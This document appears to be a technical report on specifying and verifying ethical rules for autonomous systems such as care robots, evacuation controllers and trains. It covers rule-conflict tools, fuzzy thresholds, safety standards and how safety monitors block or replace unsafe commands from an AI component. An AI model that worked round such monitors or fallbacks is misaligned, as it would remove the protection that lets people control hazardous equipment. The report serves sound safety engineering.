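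*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the language exactly. "When" introduces an event, such as a fall, and may add a condition on a measure, which is a value the system can read at any time. "Then" introduces the response, "within" sets a time limit, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the system misses the limit. "Unless" introduces an exception, with or without a replacement response.

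If several exceptions to a rule apply, the last one takes precedence. For example, one rule requires a firefighting drone to sound an alarm when its camera starts. Under the first exception, the drone must fly home instead if a person is nearby, and under the second, the rule requires nothing if the temperature is above 35 °C. With a person nearby at 40 °C, both exceptions apply, so the second takes precedence and the drone may keep filming.

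Assadi and Inverardi avoid "unless" because logicians interpret the word in more than one way, and write IF–THEN–ELSE instead. The lawyers, ethicists and other experts who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues strongly preferred "unless", which they found easier to read in rules with several exceptions. Either form works, but in an IF–THEN–ELSE list the first true condition determines the action. If a programmer converts the drone's rule without reversing the order of its exceptions, the drone will return home at 40 °C.

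### Giving vague words a measurable meaning

Time limits are easier to make testable than words that describe a person's state. The experts had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with a number and a unit. It is harder to define "highly distressed", the condition under which Assadi and Inverardi's care robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

As described earlier, the robot averages the outputs of fuzzy rules about the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each rule's output *D* is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, for low, medium or high distress. Its weight *w* is the smallest of the four degrees to which the inputs match it, so one poor match is enough to make the rule weak. The full formula is:

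distress = (*w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose a "medium" rule has a weight of 0.4 and a "high" rule 0.3. The score is (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.7, or about 0.63. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

A usable rule base has exactly one output for each of the 81 (3⁴) combinations of inputs. The paper gives a figure of up to 243 (3⁵) rules because it also counts the three possible outputs. If the rule base contained all 243, every combination would lead to low, medium and high distress at once, the score would always be 0.5, and the robot would never open the curtains for an undressed user. An assessor can therefore ask for a table with 81 rows and check that each has a single output.

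Choosing 0.6 as the threshold is an ethical decision, because no formula can settle whether it is worse to expose people who are undressed and only moderately upset or to ignore people in serious distress. A lower threshold makes the first mistake more common, and a higher one makes the second more common. With a threshold of 0.65, the midpoint between "medium" and "high", the user in the paper's example would stay behind closed curtains.

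One way to justify a threshold is to state how much worse one mistake is than the other. If ignoring a highly distressed person is four times as bad as exposing someone who is not, the robot should open the curtains whenever the probability of high distress exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The fuzzy score is not a probability, so carers would first have to assess a sample of users and record how many at each score were highly distressed. That study would supply the probabilities, but somebody would still have to justify the factor of four.

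That person is the threshold's owner. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a care robot that must choose between obeying a user and giving critical medicine. In its approach, people make the moral choice in advance, as if they did not know which position they would be in, and the robot only carries it out. For the curtains, this means imagining being either the exposed user or the ignored one. Assadi and Inverardi already make the user the owner of another threshold, how much clothing counts as "dressed". The user and a doctor might together own the threshold for distress. The requirement should record the owner's name, the reason for the number and the date of the next review.

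### Checking the rules against one another

Rules that are clear individually can still fail as a set. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool that translates the rules into logical formulas and searches for sequences of events that obey or break them. They tried it on 233 rules for nine systems. The rule writers included an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and engineers. The table shows what the tool looks for and how many of its findings the rule writers confirmed.

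| Problem | How the tool recognises it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, whatever the system does next breaks a rule | 20 |
| Redundancy | Nobody can break the rule while obeying all the others | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The system cannot do something it exists to do without breaking a rule | 2 |
| Gap | The system can obey every rule and still cause a harm on the designers' list | 38 |

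(These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. A later paper on the same tool reports 40 issues in 233 rules.)

More than half of the problems were gaps, and 60% of the repairs added a rule. The system most like those used in a plant, an industrial robot that works beside people, had 20 rules with no conflicts, two redundancies and six gaps. A certifier who checked only for contradictions between rules would have missed most of the problems.

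The care robot shows why people overlook conflicts between rules that arise only with certain timing. Besides the rule about falls, it has a rule to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If someone falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot must call by the third minute but may not call until the fourth. If the alarm sounds after three minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time. Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, but then a person's refusal prevents a call for only one minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have respected the refusal for longer, so even changing the timing involves an ethical choice.

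The same rule is too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot consent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. The corrected rule forbids calling without consent only when the person is responsive, so the robot must also be able to detect whether they are.

Getir Yaman and colleagues use a different tool, which compares rules in pairs. For the drone, it found eight conflicting and 22 redundant pairs among 17 rules, and the experts reduced the set to nine. For a robot that helps people dress, it found three conflicts and six redundancies among 21 rules, which left 16. The experts confirmed every finding. The dressing robot's conflicts arose largely because experts had used different names for the same ability, which a shared glossary would have prevented.

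Consent can also change while the system is working. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient withdraws consent to outdoor tracking while the system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the system to stop, and another requires it to continue. The plant would have the same problem if a worker could switch off location tracking during an evacuation.

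The experts who know what the rules should achieve may struggle to read the tools' output. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) improves the reports from Feng and colleagues' tool by hiding irrelevant sensor values. All four people who tried both versions resolved problems faster with the new one, though four is a small sample. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain the output. The explanation may be wrong, so an assessor should keep the original sequence of events as evidence.

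A set of rules that passes the checks may still have conflicts or gaps, because the tool from Feng and colleagues does not search for certain indirect conflicts and finds gaps only for harms that somebody has listed. The people who wrote the 233 rules also co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might find the tool harder to use. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no agreed way to decide when a set of rules is sufficient.

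### Five rules for the plant controller

The plant controller needs definitions before rules. The numbers below are illustrative, and each owner would have to justify them. For example, a worker walking at 1.2 metres a second covers six metres in five seconds, so a five-second limit on the age of position data is reasonable only if an error of six metres would not change the best exit.

| Term | Measurable condition | Owner |
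|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fire | Two detectors in one zone trip within 30 seconds, or someone presses an alarm button | Fire safety manager |
| Current position | The last reading is at most five seconds old | Fire safety manager |
| Step-free need | The worker has registered for routes without stairs | The worker |
| Blocked exit | The door does not open, or the air beside it is above 60 °C | Fire engineer |
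| Brigade order | The fire brigade's commander selects an exit on the control panel | Employer and fire brigade |

The definition of a step-free need leaves out any diagnosis, because the controller needs to know only which routes a worker can use. A first draft of the rules might look like this:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fire is confirmed and the worker's position is current | Tell the worker which exit to take within 10 seconds | The worker has a step-free need |
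| 2 | A fire is confirmed, the position is current and the worker has a step-free need | Tell the worker which step-free exit to take within 10 seconds | All step-free exits are blocked; then direct the worker to a refuge within 10 seconds |
| 3 | A fire is confirmed and the position is not current | Tell the worker to follow the exit signs within 10 seconds | |
| 4 | Sensors report that an exit is blocked | Do not recommend that exit for 60 seconds | |
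| 5 | The fire brigade orders an exit | Recommend that exit to everyone within five seconds | |

A tester can now check rule 3 by switching off a worker's tag, waiting six seconds and triggering two detectors. The controller passes if, within 10 seconds, it tells the worker to follow the signs. The digital twin still chooses among the exits that the rules allow, within the legal limits on endangering one worker to save others.

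Rules 4 and 5 conflict. Suppose the sensors report the west exit blocked, and 20 seconds later the commander, who can see the door from outside, orders everyone to use it. The controller must recommend the west exit by second 25 but may not do so before second 60. Any such order in the first 55 seconds of the ban causes the same conflict. Always giving priority to either the sensors or the commander would be risky, because a sensor may be broken, or the commander may not see a fire just inside the door.

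A better solution is for the controller to show the sensor reading to the commander, who then confirms or withdraws the order. Rule 5 gets an exception: if the exit is blocked and the commander has not confirmed it, the controller must show the reading within five seconds. A new rule 6 requires the controller to recommend the exit within five seconds of a confirmation, and rule 4 no longer applies to an exit the commander has confirmed.

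The repaired rules still conflict, because the language checks an exception only when the "when" event occurs. At second 0 the commander has not confirmed, so the ban runs until second 60 even if the confirmation comes at second 30. The designers can solve this by making each report ban the exit for only three seconds and having the sensors repeat the report every two seconds. After a confirmation at second 30, the last ban ends by second 33, and the controller has until second 35 to recommend the exit. Rule 5 also needs an "otherwise" clause that shows the commander the reading, in case the sensors first report the exit blocked just after the order.

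The designers look for gaps in the rules by listing harms, such as sending a worker who cannot use stairs towards a staircase. Rule 3 allows this if the exit signs lead to stairs, and rule 5 allows it if the commander orders everyone to an upstairs exit. In both cases, workers who need a step-free route should get different instructions.

Another conflict involves more than two rules. In the formal language, rule 4 becomes three rules, one each for the west, east and north exits. Any one of them leaves two exits that the controller can recommend under rule 1, so a tool that checks rules in pairs would find no conflict. But if a network fault makes the sensors report all three exits blocked, rule 1 requires the controller to recommend an exit and rule 4 forbids it from recommending any of them. Rule 1 therefore needs another exception for this case, in which the controller sounds the plain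 alarm.

### How requirements go wrong

Designers can remove a vague adjective from a rule but reintroduce the vagueness in the name of a measure. For example, "Call for help promptly in a serious situation" may become "when the user falls, call support within one minute, unless …", where one of the exceptions uses a yes-or-no measure called "emergency". Nobody can test this rule until someone defines what makes "emergency" true, even though the rule looks precise and the tools will accept it. An assessor should trace each measure back to a sensor reading, a calculation or a person who presses a button.

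An exception can cancel the rule it belongs to. When the user falls, the dressing robot must call support within one minute, unless the user does not agree to such calls, unless there is an emergency. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's agreement except in an emergency. In their rule language, however, the last exception that applies takes precedence, and an exception without a replacement response removes the duty. As printed, the rule therefore does not require the robot to call anyone in an emergency, even if the user has agreed. A search for gaps would reveal this if somebody had listed "no call in an emergency" as a harm, but a search for conflicts would not, because a rule that requires nothing cannot contradict another. Testers can also write out every combination of exceptions (this rule has only four) and ask the experts what should happen in each.

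Designers can fit a threshold to the test cases. Suppose a distress detector misjudges 10% of users, and the assessor tests it on 20 recorded cases. The detector has a 12% chance of passing without an error. If the designers try five versions that make independent errors, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 48%, even though none is more accurate than the original. Versions that differ only in their threshold make many of the same mistakes, so trying them raises the chance by less. The winning threshold will still score better on those 20 cases than on new ones. The owner should therefore set the threshold and record the reason for it before the test, and the assessor should use cases that the designers have never seen. If the detector fails and the owner changes the threshold, the next test also needs new cases.

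## Choosing how much control the ethical component gets

The component can break even clear rules if its simulation contains an error or a classifier mistakes a fire for a steam leak. The damage then depends on what the component controls. If it can only display a message on a screen, somebody may notice the mistake in time, but nobody gets that chance when it operates the brakes and doors directly. Designers should therefore decide how much authority the component gets before they plan its tests, because that decision largely determines how much evidence an assessor will need.

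### Four designs, from advice to full control

At the lowest level of control, the component only advises people, either by recommending an exit to workers or by showing a supervisor what the digital twin predicts. In the plant's simulations, recommending the best exit saved four more lives than a plain alarm, and recommending the worst lost 16 more. A component that always recommended one of these two exits would therefore do more harm than the alarm, on average, if it chose the worst more than one time in five. An assessor should require a much lower error rate than that, because a plain alarm is cheap and never directs anyone towards the fire.

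Advice from the component suits people who have the time and information to question it, as a supervisor with camera pictures may. A worker in a smoky corridor has neither and will probably obey, so the maker should show that the component is nearly as reliable as it would need to be if it operated the doors.

Supervisors make mistakes too. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, gives the example of a driver who has not noticed black ice and takes over because the automated car seems to be going too slowly. (India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).) A plant supervisor could likewise cancel the advice to use a distant exit because she cannot see the smoke behind the near one. The report suggests giving supervisors a "what if" simulation, which in the plant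 could show the predicted result of using each exit.

A component with more authority chooses from a list of actions that the designers and the assessor have approved in advance. In the published train example, the list consists of three stopping points. At worst, a fault makes the component choose the worst action on the list, so the assessor can examine the list instead of trying to predict what the component will do. If every action is acceptable in every situation where the component can choose it, the component needs no safety claim.

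The plant's list fails this test because it always includes the east door. Designers could add a simple, separate filter that removes an exit when heat sensors along the route exceed a limit. The filter would have to be highly reliable, but the ethical component would need only enough reliability for how much the remaining exits differ. The approval must also cover changes of plan, since "go west" and "go north" may each be safe while switching between them halfway is not. This approach is the sensible default where designers can list the good options beforehand.

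The next step up is a component that may override a fixed safety rule within limits. Human drivers already have this power. When a passenger pulls the alarm on a moving European main-line train, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge it and choose a better place to stop before the train brakes automatically. An ethical component in the driver's place could fail to override the rule when it should, which would leave passengers no worse off than the rule alone would. It could also override the rule when it should not, which would remove a protection. The conditions that permit an override must therefore be as reliable as the rule they suspend. This design is justified only if the fixed rule endangers people in situations that simple logic can recognise.

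With full control, the component commands the brakes, doors and ventilation, and nothing checks its commands. A fault could make the equipment do anything it is physically capable of, such as opening the doors at 80 km/h. The maker must therefore show that the component meets the safety integrity level of the most critical function it operates. This is feasible for a short table of rules that engineers can verify completely. There is no accepted way to show this for a large neural network, so such a network should have full control only of equipment that cannot hurt anyone.

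### How a safety monitor works

A safety monitor is a simple, separately verified part that blocks or replaces unsafe commands from a more complex part. It lets designers use a component they cannot fully verify, because the safety claim rests on the monitor. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex component proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads its own sensors, so that one faulty sensor does not mislead both parts.
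3. It works out whether its fallback would still succeed if it let the command through until the next check.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it applies the fallback.

Suppose an automated truck drives through the plant at two metres a second, and the monitor's fallback is to brake. The monitor checks ten times a second, the brakes take half a second to respond, and the truck then slows by one metre per second every second. In the worst case, it travels 1.2 metres before it starts to slow and another two before it stops, so the monitor must brake when a stationary person is 3.2 metres ahead. Somebody walking towards the truck at 1.2 metres a second covers another 3.1 metres in that time, which raises the limit to 6.3 metres. The monitor does not restrict how the complex component drives when everyone is farther away than that.

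Much stricter limits would make the controller pointless. If the monitor kept the truck at a crawl everywhere, the monitor's limits would determine how the truck moved, however sophisticated the controller was. TR 5469 describes the same problem, in which a machine-learning component behind crude limits ends up behaving like the limiter.

An early monitor of this kind was the "safety bag" in Elektra, a railway signalling system that Alcatel built in Austria around 1990. One channel worked out how to set the points and signals for a train. The safety bag, which engineers had programmed separately, checked each command against safety rules, without having to assess whether the route was useful. If a command failed the check, the signal stayed red. Peter Klein described the safety bag in 1991 as an expert system, so the monitor was the part people then regarded as artificial intelligence.

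The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, has a fallback that can keep the system running. A simple, well-proven controller backs up the advanced one, and a switch transfers control to it before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. An aircraft needs such a backup because it cannot just stop. Sha's example in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the proven control laws of the older 747.

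Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology applied the idea to ethics in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor", named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine, checks a military robot's decision to fire before the weapon fires. The robot may fire only if its orders require the attack and nothing in the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbids it. The governor also weighs the expected harm to civilians. If any check fails, the robot does not fire. Critics such as Noel Sharkey doubted that a robot could tell a civilian from a soldier, which it must do to apply the governor's rules correctly.

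Newer monitors calculate their limits more precisely. Some use a barrier function, a formula that defines a set of states within which the backup can always keep the system. Others check whether an input resembles the training data, since nobody has tested the component on anything else. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 describes both methods and warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a monitor should not rely on the component's own confidence estimate. In aviation, ASTM has had a standard for such monitors, F3269, since 2017.

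The software that De Sanctis and colleagues built to enforce a care robot's ethical rules is of the same type. The robot-arm governor described earlier reverses this arrangement, because its language model is harder to verify than the robot it checks.

### The Sendai subway as a precedent

Seiji Yasunobu and Shoji Miyamoto of Hitachi developed the fuzzy logic method that drove the trains when the subway in Sendai, Japan, opened in July 1987. The controller predicted the result of each available motor and brake setting, used fuzzy rules to score the predictions for safety, comfort, energy use, running time and stopping accuracy, and applied the best setting. The ethical controller also compares the predicted results of several options, so the Sendai subway seems to be evidence that authorities will accept such a system.

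However, protection against collisions and excessive speed did not depend on the fuzzy controller. The line had automatic train control, a conventional system that set a speed limit for each section of track and applied the brakes if a train exceeded it. A driver also rode in the cab. A fault in the fuzzy controller might have given passengers a jerky ride or stopped the train in the wrong place at the platform.

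Sendai is therefore a good precedent for putting an unusual controller inside a conventional protection system, but not for letting that controller decide what the protection should do. The controller's quality still affects safety. If the protection fails once in 10,000 demands, a controller that speeds once a year will cause an unprotected overspeed about every 10,000 years, while one that speeds every day will cause one about every 27 years.

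### When stopping is the dangerous choice

All these monitors have a fallback that works. The truck brakes, the signal stays red, the robot holds its fire and the aircraft flies on older control laws. The burning train has no such fallback, because following the existing rule, "stop immediately", gave the worst simulated result in the tunnel, with 27 casualties against six for stopping at the tunnel's end. A monitor that enforced the rule would block the component when it could save lives. If the component may override the rule, the passengers' safety depends on the component, and its maker has to prove as much about it as about the emergency brake.

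A barrier function does not help, because it needs a set of safe states and a backup that can keep the system within them. Once a train is on fire in a tunnel, every available action leaves people in danger, so there are no safe states. The monitor would have to compare dangers, which is the job the designers gave to the ethical component.

The simplest partial solution is a better fixed rule. When the alarm sounds, the train stops at once unless it is in a tunnel, the line ahead is clear and it can reach the exit within, say, four minutes. In that case it stops at the exit. Modern train protection systems already track the train's position and how far the line is clear, so ordinary logic can apply this rule. Railways also plan for trains to keep moving during a fire. European rules require passenger trains built for long tunnels to be able to run for 15 minutes at 80 km/h with a fire on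 board, a distance of 20 km.

In the published simulation, such a rule would have stopped the train at the tunnel's end, as the digital twin did, so on those figures the twin adds nothing. But the rule ignores where the fire is. If flames cut off most passengers from the rest of the train, four more minutes behind closed doors might be worse than stopping in the tunnel.

Designers can take the fire's position into account by running the simulations before the train enters service. Ten tunnel zones, five coaches and three sizes of fire make 150 cases. At 200 ten-minute runs per case, 100 computers need about two days. Engineers then check the results and store the best stopping point for each case in a table. During a fire, the train looks up the stopping point in the table, and testers can try every row beforehand. The table doesn't account for other factors, such as a jammed door or an unusually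 crowded coach, and engineers have to recalculate it when the tunnel or the trains change.

If live data make a real difference, the component can have a limited power to override. It sends a request to keep the train moving, and the monitor allows this only if the exit is close enough, the line is clear and the motors work. These checks don't establish whether fewer people will die, but they limit how long a mistaken request can keep passengers shut in with the fire.

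The permission can create a new danger. Suppose the exit is 1,200 metres away, about 54 seconds at 80 km/h, and the component crashes after 30 seconds. If the monitor then withdraws its permission and brakes at 1 m/s², the train stops roughly 290 metres short of the exit after the fire has grown for most of a minute, which combines the disadvantages of both plans. Once the monitor has given permission, conventional logic should therefore drive the train out without input from the component, unless the line ahead becomes blocked.

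Designers can also allow an override only when it meets a strict threshold, such as a predicted gain of at least ten lives in each of 20 runs with slightly different sensor readings. This prevents overrides based on near-ties or lucky runs, but a wrong assumption about how smoke spreads affects all 20 runs alike. A second digital twin, built by another team from other data, might reveal that error. But it would roughly double the cost of the simulation, both teams might take their walking speeds from the same handbook, and the train would still need a default for when the twins disagree.

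Asking a person in a control centre has a similar drawback. If the answer takes 20 seconds, a train that keeps going while waiting covers about 440 metres, so the designers have already overridden the rule. If the train brakes instead, it has almost stopped when the answer comes.

For the train, the improved rule or the table should come first. A live component is worth certifying only if tests show that it saves substantially more people in cases the simpler methods handle badly. The plant is an easier case because the monitor can fall back on the plain alarm, which at least gives workers no wrong directions. But it should switch to the alarm before the first message goes out, since workers halfway to the west door may be confused by a sudden alarm without advice.

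### What IEC 61508 permits

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) interprets IEC 61508, whose second edition (2010) is still current, as recommending against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict, verify and test. The paper describes the related standards for trains, process plants and machinery as equally rigid.

Their interpretation is broader than the standard's wording. The table entry they cite, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", concerns AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a running system. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a maker may use the technique if it justifies the choice in its safety plan and the assessor agrees. That justification is hard to write because the standard contains no method for showing that a trained network is correct. For SIL 2 and above, the same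 table recommends running a monitor on a separate computer.

A third edition is nearly finished. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition deals with AI by sorting software into the three technology classes of TR 5469. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* covers class I software directly and class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although makers can still apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. The final wording may differ.

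### Technology classes and usage levels

The classes depend on how well engineers can verify the technology:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are sufficient. Simple models whose parameters engineers set by hand usually belong here, which should include small sets of fuzzy rules.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover part of the work, and additional methods can cover the rest.
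- **Class III:** no known methods reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain components of different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III. Engineers can also extract what a trained model has learned, check it and rewrite it as ordinary software, which they can treat as class I. The table of stopping points applies the same idea to a simulation.

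TR 5469 also assigns a usage level according to what the AI does. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines six levels, for which the plant and the train offer these examples:

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions automatically in a safety-related system | A trained classifier decides which doors to open in a fire |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the smoke detectors for faults |
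| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | A simulator fills the table of stopping points |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool helps engineers design a fault display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A driving controller speeds and triggers the protection system |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | A heating controller runs on a separate computer |

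Existing standards are sufficient for class I technology at every level. Class II technology needs additional requirements at every level except D, and class III technology has no accepted route to certification except at D. Only level D permits learning during operation, so the designers of the plant's controller would have to release each addition to its classifier as a new version.

It is hard to assign a level to a component that only gives advice. Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. Bad evacuation advice is worse than a plain alarm, so an assessor could reasonably choose A1 rather than C, even though the component controls no equipment. Another assessor might treat the advice as information for users, for which TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024) offers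 no method. The maker should settle the classification with the assessor before building the component.

ISO/IEC define an AI model as, among other things, a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system". A simulation of a plant fits that description, so the maker cannot avoid the question by arguing that a digital twin is not AI.

### The requirements still to come

TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply them, in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Part 1 contains the requirements, for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. All three cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. A safety monitor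 around an ethical component falls under the second use.

Progress has been slow. In May 2024, the committee deleted an earlier project for a single document. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. None of the parts appears to have been published yet. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps its draft scope, makers of class II components will have a new standard that they cannot fully apply.

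In a 2025 mailing list post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that anyone defending the use of AI in safety would currently have to explain why they took the risk. At some point, he wrote, they might instead have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. The train example shows that makers can already face the second question, although a better fixed rule may be a sufficient answer.

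### Language models and safety decisions

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' examples include fire control systems and physical access control, so the term covers an evacuation controller that operates doors.

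The agencies conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. They argue that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Their advice is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure, but any plant owner who ignored it would be asked to justify that after an accident. Language models have improved since the advice was published, which weakens the argument about accuracy. A maker would still need a way to demonstrate that a model is reliable enough in rare emergencies, which better average performance does not show.

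Language models can still be used for tasks less directly involved in the decision. CISA and its partners expect them to be used mostly in business networks, on data exported from the plant. For example, an employer could use one to summarise the records of an evacuation drill, where a mistake in the summary would not direct anyone to the wrong exit.

For other kinds of AI, the agencies advise owners to limit active control by the AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also recommend thresholds at which the system reverts to conventional automation or manual control. On a driverless train with today's fixed rule, reverting to conventional automation would mean stopping in the tunnel. Improving that rule therefore helps even if the railway later adds an ethical component, because the train would fall back on the rule when the component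 fails.

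## Verifying rule-based and fuzzy components

A test shows only what a component did in the cases tried. If engineers have written down the component's rules, they can sometimes prove a statement about every case, such as "the controller never recommends an exit that it believes is blocked". This is verification in the strict sense because it checks the component against a written requirement. The proof does not establish that the requirement is good or that the controller's beliefs are true. It may also rest on an assumption that fails in ordinary use, as a published check of fuzzy ethical rules shows.

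### From fuzzy rules to a graph

Abeer Dyoub and Francesca Lisi of the University of Bari check fuzzy ethical rules for structural errors by turning the rules into a graph. They described the method in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) and added checks on moral principles in *fEDM+* (2026).

Their example is a care robot that brings medicine to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, and fuzzy rules turn the two ratings into a risk of physical harm:

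| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1, which expresses the experts' confidence in it. Each rule also has tags for the principles it serves: autonomy (respecting the patient's decision), beneficence (doing good) or nonmaleficence (avoiding harm).

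The designers wrote six rules, some of which contain "or". The first step, normalisation, splits these into rules without "or". For example, one rule assigns low risk to four combinations of severity and mental condition, so it becomes four rules. The six rules become twelve, one for each of the nine cells in the table and one for each of the three actions.

The next step turns the rules into a Petri net, a diagram made of places and transitions. Here a place stands for a statement, such as "severity is low", and a transition stands for a rule. A token in a place means its statement is true. When all of a rule's conditions have tokens, the rule can fire, which puts a token in the place for its conclusion. In a fuzzy Petri net, each token carries a degree of truth. The conclusion's degree is the lowest degree among the conditions, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor. The care robot's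 net has twelve places and twelve transitions.

Dyoub and Lisi then draw a graph of every state the net can reach. They start with one label for severity and one for mental condition, which gives nine starting states. Each leads to one of three risk levels and then to one of three actions, so the graph has 15 states. An analyst searches it for four kinds of error, shown here with examples from an evacuation controller:

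| Error | Example | Sign in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule covers smoke at the west door together with a crowd at the east door | A path ends before it reaches an action |
| Contradiction | One chain of rules recommends the west door and another forbids it | One starting state leads to opposite conclusions |
| Circular rules | "Crowded" follows from "slow", and "slow" follows from "crowded" | A path returns to an earlier state |
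| Redundant rule | One rule closes a route in heavy smoke, another in heavy smoke and heat | Removing a rule changes no conclusion |

The 2026 version uses the tags for further checks. Every principle on the designers' list needs at least one rule, and no two rules may have the same conditions, conclusion and tags. Rules with incompatible principles must not apply in the same state. For the care robot, Dyoub and Lisi treat autonomy and nonmaleficence as incompatible.

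The care robot passed every check, but some of the checks are weak. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that no rule is missing because all the places and transitions exist. If the designers had forgotten the rule for a severely ill patient in a bad mental condition, every place would still exist, because other rules use high severity, bad mental condition and high risk. But the robot would have no response to the patient most at risk. An assessor should therefore trace every starting state to an action.

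The check for uncovered principles is also easy to pass, because it counts tags that the designers attach themselves. Biomedical ethics has a fourth principle, justice, which Dyoub and Lisi leave out because they consider it unlikely to arise in dilemmas of this kind. If they were wrong, the check would not reveal the mistake, because it covers only the principles on the list.

### When two labels are true at once

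Dyoub and Lisi report that an autonomy rule and a nonmaleficence rule never apply in the same state with incompatible results. This is true of their 15 states because each starting state has exactly one label per input. In fuzzy logic, however, neighbouring labels can both be partly true.

*fEDM+* does not give its membership functions, but *ff4ERA* (2025), from the same university, gives some for a similar robot. "Low" severity falls from 1 at a rating of 1 to 0 at a rating of 5, and "medium" rises from 0 at a rating of 3 to 1 at a rating of 5. At a rating of 4, severity is therefore low to the degree (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25 and medium to the degree (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. If the patient's mental condition is fully "bad", two of the risk rules apply:

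| Rule | Degree of the risk | Degree of the action | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity and bad condition: low risk | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | Accept: 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 | Autonomy |
| Medium severity and bad condition: high risk | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Try again now: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | Nonmaleficence, beneficence |

Dyoub and Lisi count a rule as applicable if all its conditions are true to a degree above zero. Under that definition, this patient produces the conflict that their graph appears to rule out.

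If the robot averages the risks into a single percentage before it chooses an action, the conflict between accepting and trying again now disappears, but another arises. With the output functions from *ff4ERA*, and ignoring certainty factors, the average is about 59%. A risk of 59% is medium to the degree 0.64 and high to the degree 0.18, so "try again later" (tagged autonomy) and "try again now" (tagged nonmaleficence) both apply. Neither of the original rules gave a medium risk.

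The robot's published outputs also suggest that its labels overlap. In *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, Dyoub and Lisi describe an early version that gave a patient a risk of 35%, between "low" and "medium". In *fEDM+*, the scores from a run with a risk of 63.1% imply degrees of 0.81 for trying now and 0.49 for trying later, if each stakeholder in the comparison expected a single action.

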